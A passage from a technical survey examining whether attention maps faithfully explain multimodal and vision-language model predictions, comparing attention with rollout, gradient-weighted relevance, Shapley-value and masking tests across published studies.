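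Real layers add their input back to their output, so the mixing is weaker than this. Brunner and colleagues estimated the mixing in BERT from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input token changes a later vector. A position's own token contributed steadily less with depth, but usually still more than any other single token. Most of the rest came from nearby words.

In many vision-language models, the image tokens come before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones. Text tokens can then take in image content, but image tokens can't take in the question's content. The text tokens receive a large share of attention in the last layers, but they may already contain image content, so this share is not good evidence that the model neglects the image. MISA does not have this problem, because it encodes each modality in a separate pass and doesn't mix them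 before the fusion layer.

### What averages hide

Most published maps are averages over heads, examples or both. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 in one clip, and a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 in another. Multiplying the average weight (0.5) by the average length (2.55) gives a contribution of about 1.3, but the true average contribution is (0.09 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.3. Each weight therefore has to be multiplied by the length of its value vector before averaging.

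Averaging attention weights over heads can hide cancellation. For example, two heads might both give a token a weight of 0.9, while its value vector is (1, 0) in one head and (−1, 0) in the other. If the layer adds the heads' outputs, the token contributes nothing, but the averaged map still shows 0.9. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding the token's weighted vectors across all heads and then measuring the length of the sum.

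Attention heads also have different functions. Kang and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on the part of the image that the question is about, while others spread their attention over scattered patches. Averaging attention across both kinds of head produces a map that doesn't accurately describe either kind.

### The 2019 debate

Three papers from 2019 tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They studied text classifiers and similar models, and tested only the attention layer nearest the output. None covered multimodal models or transformers, but their arguments apply to those models too.

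Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text.

To test the first requirement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left a word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65,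 as one would expect if context mixing is a large part of the problem.

To test the second, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. If two maps that highlight different words lead to the same prediction, neither can establish that the model made the prediction because of the highlighted words.

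Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's inputs by importance, ignoring what the encoder had already mixed into those inputs. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

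Removing the input with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but the decision rarely changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, the decision stayed the same after either removal for 84 to 90 per cent of the documents, depending on the dataset. This may be partly because sentences are redundant, as when several sentences in a question about sport each reveal the topic.

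Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one by one, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their strongest point is that it falls short even on this easier test, which doesn't require tracing the vectors back to the original words. However, the test covers only classification and only the last attention layer.

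Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so weights set by hand for one review do not belong to any model. The search is also too easy, because an average IMDb review has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve. And finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

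They ran four experiments of their own.

- **Uniform weights.** They trained models that had to weight all words equally. On a set of news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Where attention makes no difference, shuffling it can't show anything about explanation. On the diabetes records, learned weights did help (0.775 against 0.706).
- **Random starting points.** They trained the same model eight times to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one dataset they barely changed, while on the diabetes records they varied a lot for one of the two classes, so very different alternative weights are less surprising there.
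- **Weights as guides.** They gave the trained weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to match the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible. On IMDb, such a model reached an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different weights, though they were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found. When the simpler model received weights from a trained adversary, it scored only 0.700, worse than with equal weights.

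Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest evidence comes from their third and fourth experiments. The learned weights contain information about which words matter for the task, while the adversary's weights mostly don't. This is evidence about the task, but it does not show that the original model relied on the words with high weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and they distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. On their account, attention may still provide a plausible explanation.

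The reply does not make the even weights on shared vectors more informative. The trained layer produces those weights, so they pass the test that the alternative weights failed, but they would be the same whichever modality had supplied the content. The test with uniform weights would be more useful for fusion models. If a model like MISA did equally well with all six weights fixed at 1/6, its attention figure could not explain its accuracy.

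Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, later measured the mutual information between the vectors entering the attention layer and the model's output. With a BiLSTM and one common type of attention, vectors with higher weights tended to carry more information about the output. When the weights were nearly equal, their order didn't reliably show which vector carried more. So a small difference between the weights of the shared face and shared voice vectors is weak evidence that one matters more than the other.

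*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that there is little reason to prefer attention over saliency methods for finding out which inputs a prediction depended on, because saliency methods were designed for that purpose.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to repair the maps by accounting for context mixing. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). For each layer, one averages the attention map A with the identity matrix I, which represents the layer's input being added back to its output:

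Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I.

One then multiplies these matrices across all layers. In the example with the word and the frame, the word's row, written as (weight on the word, weight on the frame), changes from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.95, 0.05) in the second. The frame's share of the final vector is the sum over two paths. Frame content that entered the word's vector in the first layer contributes 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and content taken directly from the frame in the second layer contributes 0.05. The total is 0.43, compared with 0.10 in the second layer's map alone.

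Rollout doesn't solve the other problems. It uses weights without value vectors, so a sink passes on its full weight through every layer. The factor of 0.5 is a convention, and the true proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors the layer adds. The result is also the same for every possible answer, so it can't show that the frame counted towards "sarcastic" and against "sincere". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) point out in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that contributions for and against an answer add up when they should cancel. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much attention can flow from each input to the output, but Chefer and colleagues consider it too slow for large evaluations.

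### Gradient-weighted relevance

The method that Chefer and colleagues propose gives each attention weight a second factor, the gradient of the answer's score y with respect to that weight. For each layer they compute

Ā = average over heads of (∂y/∂A × A)⁺,

where the multiplication is entry by entry and the plus sign means that negative results become 0.

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient accounts for much of what the weight alone leaves out. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output, the gradient with respect to weight αⱼ is the dot product g · vⱼ, so the product is αⱼ(g · vⱼ). This product is large only if the value vector is long and points in a direction that raises the score. For the earlier word and frame, suppose g has length 1. If the word's value vector points along g and the frame's is at right angles to it, the products are 0.09 and 0.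 If both point along g, the products are 0.09 and 0.5. A sink with a short value vector gets a small product despite its large weight, and a head that does not affect the answer contributes almost nothing to the average.

The next step tracks how tokens mix across layers. A relevance table R starts as the identity matrix, because each token initially represents only itself, and each self-attention layer updates it by R ← R + ĀR. If image and text tokens form one sequence, the method uses only this rule. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, also combined relevance scores with gradients, but only for self-attention.

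For models with cross-attention, the method needs separate tables for text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The two tables between modalities start at zero because no content has passed between them yet. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the method multiplies the cross-attention map by the text to text and image to image tables. This traces relevance back to the original words and patches, not just to the mixed vectors. To explain a classification, one reads the row for the token that the classifier uses.

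Because the method discards negative products, it can't show that a token counted against an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to CLIP with correct captions and with captions containing one wrong phrase. The image maps hardly changed, and the wrong word got about the same relevance as the correct one. Parcalabescu and Frank also see no clear way to combine the four kinds of attention into one score for how much each modality contributed.

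Gradients can also miss redundant content, which is a particular problem for shared features. Suppose a score for agitation is min(1, f + v), where f is 1 if the face shows agitation and v is 1 if the voice does. When both show it, a small change in either leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are 0, so the method assigns neither modality any relevance, even though removing both signals would lower the score to 0.

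If the three shared vectors are identical, they have the same weights, values and gradients in the fusion layer, so rollout and gradient weighting still divide the credit evenly among them. If the vectors have collapsed to a constant that happens to raise the score, they receive positive relevance even though they carry no information about the clip.

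## Attention compared with the effect of removing inputs

Gradients can miss content that the face and the voice both carry, as in the last example. Removing an input is cruder but measures its contribution directly, so researchers use it to check attention maps. The result depends on what they put in the input's place, and on whether the map is supposed to show what the model used or whether the model's answer is right.

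### Leave-one-out, shuffling and Shapley values

The simplest yardstick is leave-one-out. One runs the model with and without a modality and takes the difference in output as that modality's contribution. Shuffling instead gives each clip the voice from another, randomly chosen clip and measures how far accuracy falls, so the model still receives a real voice. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a reward fairly among cooperating players, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the reward. With n inputs, the value of input j is

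φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and val(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S. The weights make φⱼ the average gain from adding input j, taken over every order in which one could add the inputs. For a face and a voice, the formula reduces to

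φ_face = ½ [val(face) − val(nothing)] + ½ [val(both) − val(voice)].

When face and voice both show agitation in a clip, f = v = 1. The earlier agitation score, min(1, f + v), reaches 1 with either signal alone, while a model that computes f × v needs both. A missing modality counts as 0.

| Model | Nothing | Face only | Voice only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
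| min(1, f + v) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| f × v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

For the model that needs only one signal, leave-one-out gives each modality a contribution of 0, although removing both would change the output. For the model that needs both, it gives each modality a contribution of 1, so the contributions add up to 2 for an output of 1. Shapley values always add up to the total change in output, but here they are the same for both models, so on their own they can't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

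The two halves of the formula can. The first bracket is what the face achieves alone, and the second is what it adds when the voice is already there. They are 1 and 0 for min(1, f + v), and 0 and 1 for f × v. Subtracting the first bracket from the second gives

val(both) − val(face) − val(voice) + val(nothing),

which is −1 for the redundant case and +1 for the synergistic one. Printing both brackets would therefore cost a paper nothing extra and tell the reader more than their average does.

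Shuffling the voices across speakers doesn't distinguish the two models either. Suppose half of the speakers in a dataset are agitated in both face and voice, and the rest are calm in both. After shuffling, half of the calm speakers have an agitated voice, and min(1, f + v) misclassifies them. Half of the agitated speakers have a calm voice, and f × v misclassifies them. Accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent for both models.

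Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee proposed a test specifically for interaction in 2020, called EMAP. It replaces the model's score for a face x and a voice y with

(average score of x with every voice) + (average score of y with every face) − (average score over all pairs).

The new score is the closest approximation to the model's score that can be made by adding a part from the face to a part from the voice. If accuracy falls when the new score replaces the model's, the model was benefiting from an interaction between the modalities. For a perfect model of the sarcasm target a XOR b from the worked example, each average is ½, so the new score is ½ for every clip and predictions from it are no better than guessing.

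EMAP can also miss an interaction. If a model computes f × v, where the two signals are independent and each is present half the time, EMAP's scores are 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is. With a threshold of ½, these scores give the same decisions as the original ones. So unchanged accuracy means that an additive model would have done as well on this dataset, but the model itself may still combine the signals non-additively.

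### What to put in place of a removed input

A common objection to these tests is that they use inputs unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph with a grey square in it or a cheerful face paired with a grieving voice. The model may respond to them differently than it does to ordinary inputs.

The value that replaces a removed input also matters, because it can determine which model appears to need that input. The table above represents a missing voice by v = 0, which is also the value for a calm voice. On the half-agitated dataset, removing the voice then leaves min(1, f + v) correct on every clip, while f × v always outputs 0 and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If the replacement were v = 1, the value for an agitated voice, the results would be reversed. The model f × v would stay correct on every clip, while min(1, f + v) would always output 1 and its accuracy would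 fall to 50 per cent.

*A matter of attitude* (2023), a study of saliency maps for image classifiers, makes the same point about pixels. A pixel can't be deleted, only replaced with another value, which introduces an unknown bias. In the study's tests, replacing pixels with black favoured one kind of saliency map and replacing them with white favoured another. Repeating a test with a second replacement value is an easy partial check.

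### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank use Shapley values to measure how much a vision-language model relies on each modality. Their method, MM-SHAP, treats every word and image patch as a player. To remove a word they substitute the model's mask token, and to remove a patch they set its pixels to zero. They then add up the absolute Shapley values within each modality. The text's share is

T-SHAP = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|).

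Calculating Shapley values exactly for 40 tokens would require testing more than a trillion token subsets. MM-SHAP samples 81, so its result for a single example is rough, and it relies on the errors averaging out over a dataset.

Parcalabescu and Frank had two reasons for not measuring the fall in accuracy instead. If the model's answer is already wrong, there is no accuracy to lose, even if the model relied heavily on the image and misread it. And when the model's task is to judge whether an image and a caption match, removing one of them can be meaningless. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will probably also reject it without the picture, so the image appears to have contributed nothing.

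They rejected attention as well, partly for the reasons given earlier and partly because, they argue, it doesn't divide the output fairly. Shapley values add up to the change in output, so their total over all the words is meaningful, whereas the attention weights in each row add up to 1 whatever the output is.

Different measures led to different conclusions about how much real models rely on text and images. LXMERT, an early model with cross-attention, answered 72.5 per cent of questions about images correctly, 31 per cent without the image and 8 per cent without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these figures describe the task more than the model, because a question like "How many...?" already reveals the type of answer. A score based on shuffling gave 41.6 for text and 32.5 for the image, so LXMERT seemed to rely more on text, but MM-SHAP gave text a share of 51.5 per cent,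 which is close to balanced. On a benchmark of captions with one wrong phrase, LXMERT's text share was 41.9 per cent, CLIP's was 50.7, and those of four versions of the ALBEF model were between 56 and 62.

MM-SHAP also has the problem with redundancy and synergy, since it would give the face and the voice 50 per cent each for both models in the table. Because it adds absolute values, two patches with values of +0.3 and −0.3 count as 0.6 for the image even though they cancel. Parcalabescu and Frank chose this deliberately because they wanted to know whether a token is active, regardless of its direction. The share also doesn't measure how large the contributions are. One ALBEF version rejected every caption on the benchmark, right or wrong, and still had a text share of 62.4 per cent.

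### Cross-attention in speech models

Speech recognition is a good place to test attention maps because people already use them, for example to work out when a speaker said each word. A speech-to-text model encodes the recording as a sequence of vectors and draws on them through cross-attention as it writes each word. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention maps with the effect of removing parts of the sound.

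The researchers divided each recording's spectrogram, a picture of its energy by time and frequency, into regions. They silenced each region with a probability of one half, repeated this 20,000 times, and measured how much the probabilities for each written token changed. Regions whose removal changed the probabilities most got high relevance scores. They then took the highest score at each moment and computed its correlation with the attention weight, across all tokens and moments.

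For an English-only model, the correlation reached 0.588 in the last of six layers, averaged over that layer's eight heads. The first two layers stayed below 0.18. No single head exceeded 0.52, which is a problem for applications that take timings from a single head. Larger models for English and Italian reached 0.639 on English transcription but only about 0.49 on Italian.

Context mixing could explain part of the gap, because the encoder has already blended neighbouring sounds before the attention layer receives them. To test this, Papi and colleagues removed the encoder's output vectors instead of the sound, so that both measurements applied to the same vectors. The correlations of the layer-averaged maps rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Context mixing therefore explains part of the gap, but attention is an incomplete guide even to the vectors it weights directly.

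The paper summarises these results as attention capturing about 50 per cent of input relevance and, at best, 52 to 75 per cent of the relevance of the encoder's output. Those percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, not shares of relevance, so "about 50 per cent" is generous. A correlation of 0.588 means that one measure accounts for about 35 per cent of the variance in the other, and correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 correspond to 27 to 57 per cent.

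Papi and colleagues also silenced the most important moments step by step and measured how quickly transcription got worse, on a scale where a higher score means a better explanation. Attention scored 41.2. The relevance scores got 52.9 at the same time resolution, and 91.3 when they could also pick out frequencies, which attention can't do. This test somewhat favours the relevance scores, because they are themselves computed by silencing parts of the input. Computing them took about 27 hours for the smallest model and up to eight days for the largest, whereas the model computes its attention weights anyway.

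### Does attention show that the answer is right?

The speech experiments test whether attention shows what the model used. Many people who look at a heatmap want to know whether the model is right, and they are inclined to trust a diagnosis if the map is focused on the tumour.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this inference on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention from each answer's tokens to the image patches, then measured how spread out it was and how many separate clusters the strongest patches formed. Across 3,090 pooled examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for the spread. The confidence intervals lie within 0.05 of zero, so a large effect is unlikely in the pooled data.

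The attended patches still mattered, since masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. A model can depend on a region and still misinterpret it. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster when it had to say whether a dog was wearing a collar, but it wrongly answered no.

Both results are weaker than they look. Hiding 30 per cent of a picture is likely to do some harm whichever patches are hidden, and Mann and colleagues do not compare these drops with the effect of hiding randomly chosen patches. The correlations concern only how concentrated the attention is, so attention focused on the wrong object counts the same as attention focused on the right one. Pooling results across models can also hide differences between them. The best set of attention features explained 8 per cent of the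 variance in correctness for PaliGemma, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, and under 1 per cent for the other two models.

Attention weights give some information about whether an answer is correct, but other signals give more. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A linear probe on one layer's hidden state did so 95.6 per cent of the time on yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The same kind of probe reached 97.1 per cent for Qwen2-VL but 73.8 per cent for PaliGemma.

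*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, reports the same study with the same headline figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

Whether attention falls in the right place is a separate question from how concentrated it is. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image containing the evidence for the answer. Early layers gave most of their attention to the text. In deeper layers, the marked region received much more attention than the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly. The errors included refusing to answer although the evidence was there, and giving a plausible product name that wasn't in the picture. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which attention is on the right region but the generated text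 gives that region the wrong attribute.

Liu and colleagues interpret their result as the model perceiving the evidence but failing to use it. The attention maps can't establish that, because they would look the same whether the model ignored the marked region or relied on it and misread it. Hiding the region and checking whether the wrong answer changes would help to tell these apart.

Their follow-up experiment does show that the maps can be useful. They picked the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions, for which about 100 annotated examples were enough. They then highlighted the regions those layers attended to and gave the model the altered image. This improved the accuracy of models from four families (LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL) without further training. So some layers' attention locates evidence that the model doesn't fully use.

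### Masking the regions that attention picks out

The most favourable result for attention comes from DLR, a model presented in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026). DLR adds a small module to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model needs to check a point in its reasoning against the image, the module uses cross-attention to collect the relevant content into 32 vectors and passes them back to the model. On V* Bench, which tests how well models recognise fine details and relative positions, DLR answered 83.8 per cent of questions correctly. Masking randomly chosen regions of the image lowered this to 77.7 per cent, while masking the same number of regions chosen using the module's attention lowered it to 36.5 per cent.

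A fall of 47.3 points against 6.1 is strong evidence that this attention map identifies regions the answer depends on. But the result may not carry over to other models, because this map was partly trained to be informative. Training rewarded the module for matching a reference attention map from a separate vision-language model whenever the final answer was correct. Masking pixels also hides a region from the whole model, not only from the module, so the test does not show that the content reached the answer through those attention weights.

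Ordinary attention does much worse on a similar test. *AnswerMap* (September 2026) introduces a way of making maps without looking inside the model. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the strip contains the thing in question. Each cell's value is its row's probability of "yes" multiplied by its column's. To compare these maps with others, the researchers greyed out the 8 of 64 cells that each map ranked highest. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers that changed. TextVQA has questions about writing in images, and GQA has questions about objects and how they relate.

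| Map | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Removing one cell at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, deleting the cells with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random cells, but on GQA it did no better than chance. Removing the regions that AnswerMap identified changed 22.4 per cent of the GQA answers, so attention missed regions that mattered, and redundant evidence in the images does not fully explain the result. Gradient-weighted relevance, the method of Chefer and colleagues described earlier, uses the same attention weights and did far better, which suggests that much of the problem comes from reading the weights without considering their effect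 on the answer. On TextVQA, blurring the deleted cells instead of greying them changed no figure by more than 1.3 points, so the choice of replacement seems to matter little there.

In a second test, the researchers asked the model to point at an object and checked whether each map gave a high value to that spot. Attention ranked the right cell above a random one only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. *AnswerMap* attributes this to attention sinks. The result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that deep layers attend to the evidence. Part of the difference may be due to the measure. Liu and colleagues compared average attention inside and outside the marked region, and a few strongly weighted patches can raise an average. A ranking over all cells gives a low score whenever sinks elsewhere receive more attention than the object. Results also vary by model.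 For the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer ranked the right cell higher 63 per cent of the time.

Removing one cell at a time is leave-one-out applied to an image, so a cell likewise scores nothing if the rest of the image makes up for its absence. *AnswerMap* measures the other term of the Shapley formula, which is what a strip achieves alone. It also reports that Song and colleagues, in 2026, found many cases in which no single attended region was necessary for the answer. In those cases a masking test would count against the map even if the model had used every region the map highlights. If the query matches two objects, *AnswerMap* also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column. Its scores come from new questions about strips of the image, so they don't describe the computation that produced the original answer.

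In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) combine attention over all heads and layers into maps that show which parts of a chart a model used for each word of its answer. They report that a deletion test confirms that the maps are faithful. Charts, like TextVQA, may be a favourable case for attention maps because the evidence for an answer is often a label or a bar in one place.

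Another approach is to choose the attention heads by their effect. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the score of a generated word would fall if one head could no longer attend to a set R of image patches:

Δ ≈ Σ_R Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_R Aⱼ).

Here Aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, Gⱼ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, and an input word has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. Then Ḡ is 1.5, and the estimated fall is 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. This is correct if the score is the sum of weights times gradients, because blocking the patch moves all its weight to the input word and the score falls from 1.5 to 1.

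Subtracting Ḡ is important because it accounts for cases where one modality duplicates another's content. If the patch and the word both had a gradient of 2, the estimate would be 0 even if the patch had a weight of 0.9, because the word would supply the same thing once it received the patch's weight.

WISH ranks all heads by this estimate and keeps the top ones, for example 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads for the word "sheep" in one caption. It then draws the map from their gradients, without the attention weights. In tests on six models, blocking the heads it selected affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. Its maps also show why plausibility is a poor standard for judging a map. For the phrase "a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse. A reader who expects an article to have no visual content would call that an error, but the model may be preparing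 the next word.

### When the benchmark needs little of the image

A masking test can also fail because the benchmark is too easy. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Randomly dropping 75 per cent of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model by only about 3 per cent. Two larger models did not decline steadily, and both scored slightly higher with a quarter of the tokens removed. Every model fell to near chance without any image, so the models do need the picture, but a small part of it is often enough.

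Tokens can carry content from neighbouring patches, so dropping them may remove less than it seems to. Lan and colleagues therefore also altered the images. In pictures that contained the object in question, they either painted over its exact outline or covered a box around it in black. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for two of the seven models.

| Model | Original | Object painted over | Box covered |
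|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 |

Most answers did not change when the object was removed. A black silhouette still shows the object's shape, which may be why covering the whole box had more effect. The rest of the scene also suggests what belongs there. When the researchers used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one, the six models they tested still answered "yes" 27 to 63 per cent of the time.

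If a model attends to a baseball glove and still answers "yes" after the glove is removed, the glove may have contributed nothing, or the baseball field around it may have been enough to support the same answer. Leave-one-out on the final answer gives the glove a score of 0 in both cases, which complicates the comparison with attention.

Lan and colleagues found that log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model prefers "yes", is a more sensitive measure than the number of changed answers. Painting over the object lowered this margin even though most of the answers stayed the same. Counting changed answers therefore misses some of an input's contribution, and a test of an attention map will detect more of it if val(S) is the probability of the answer.
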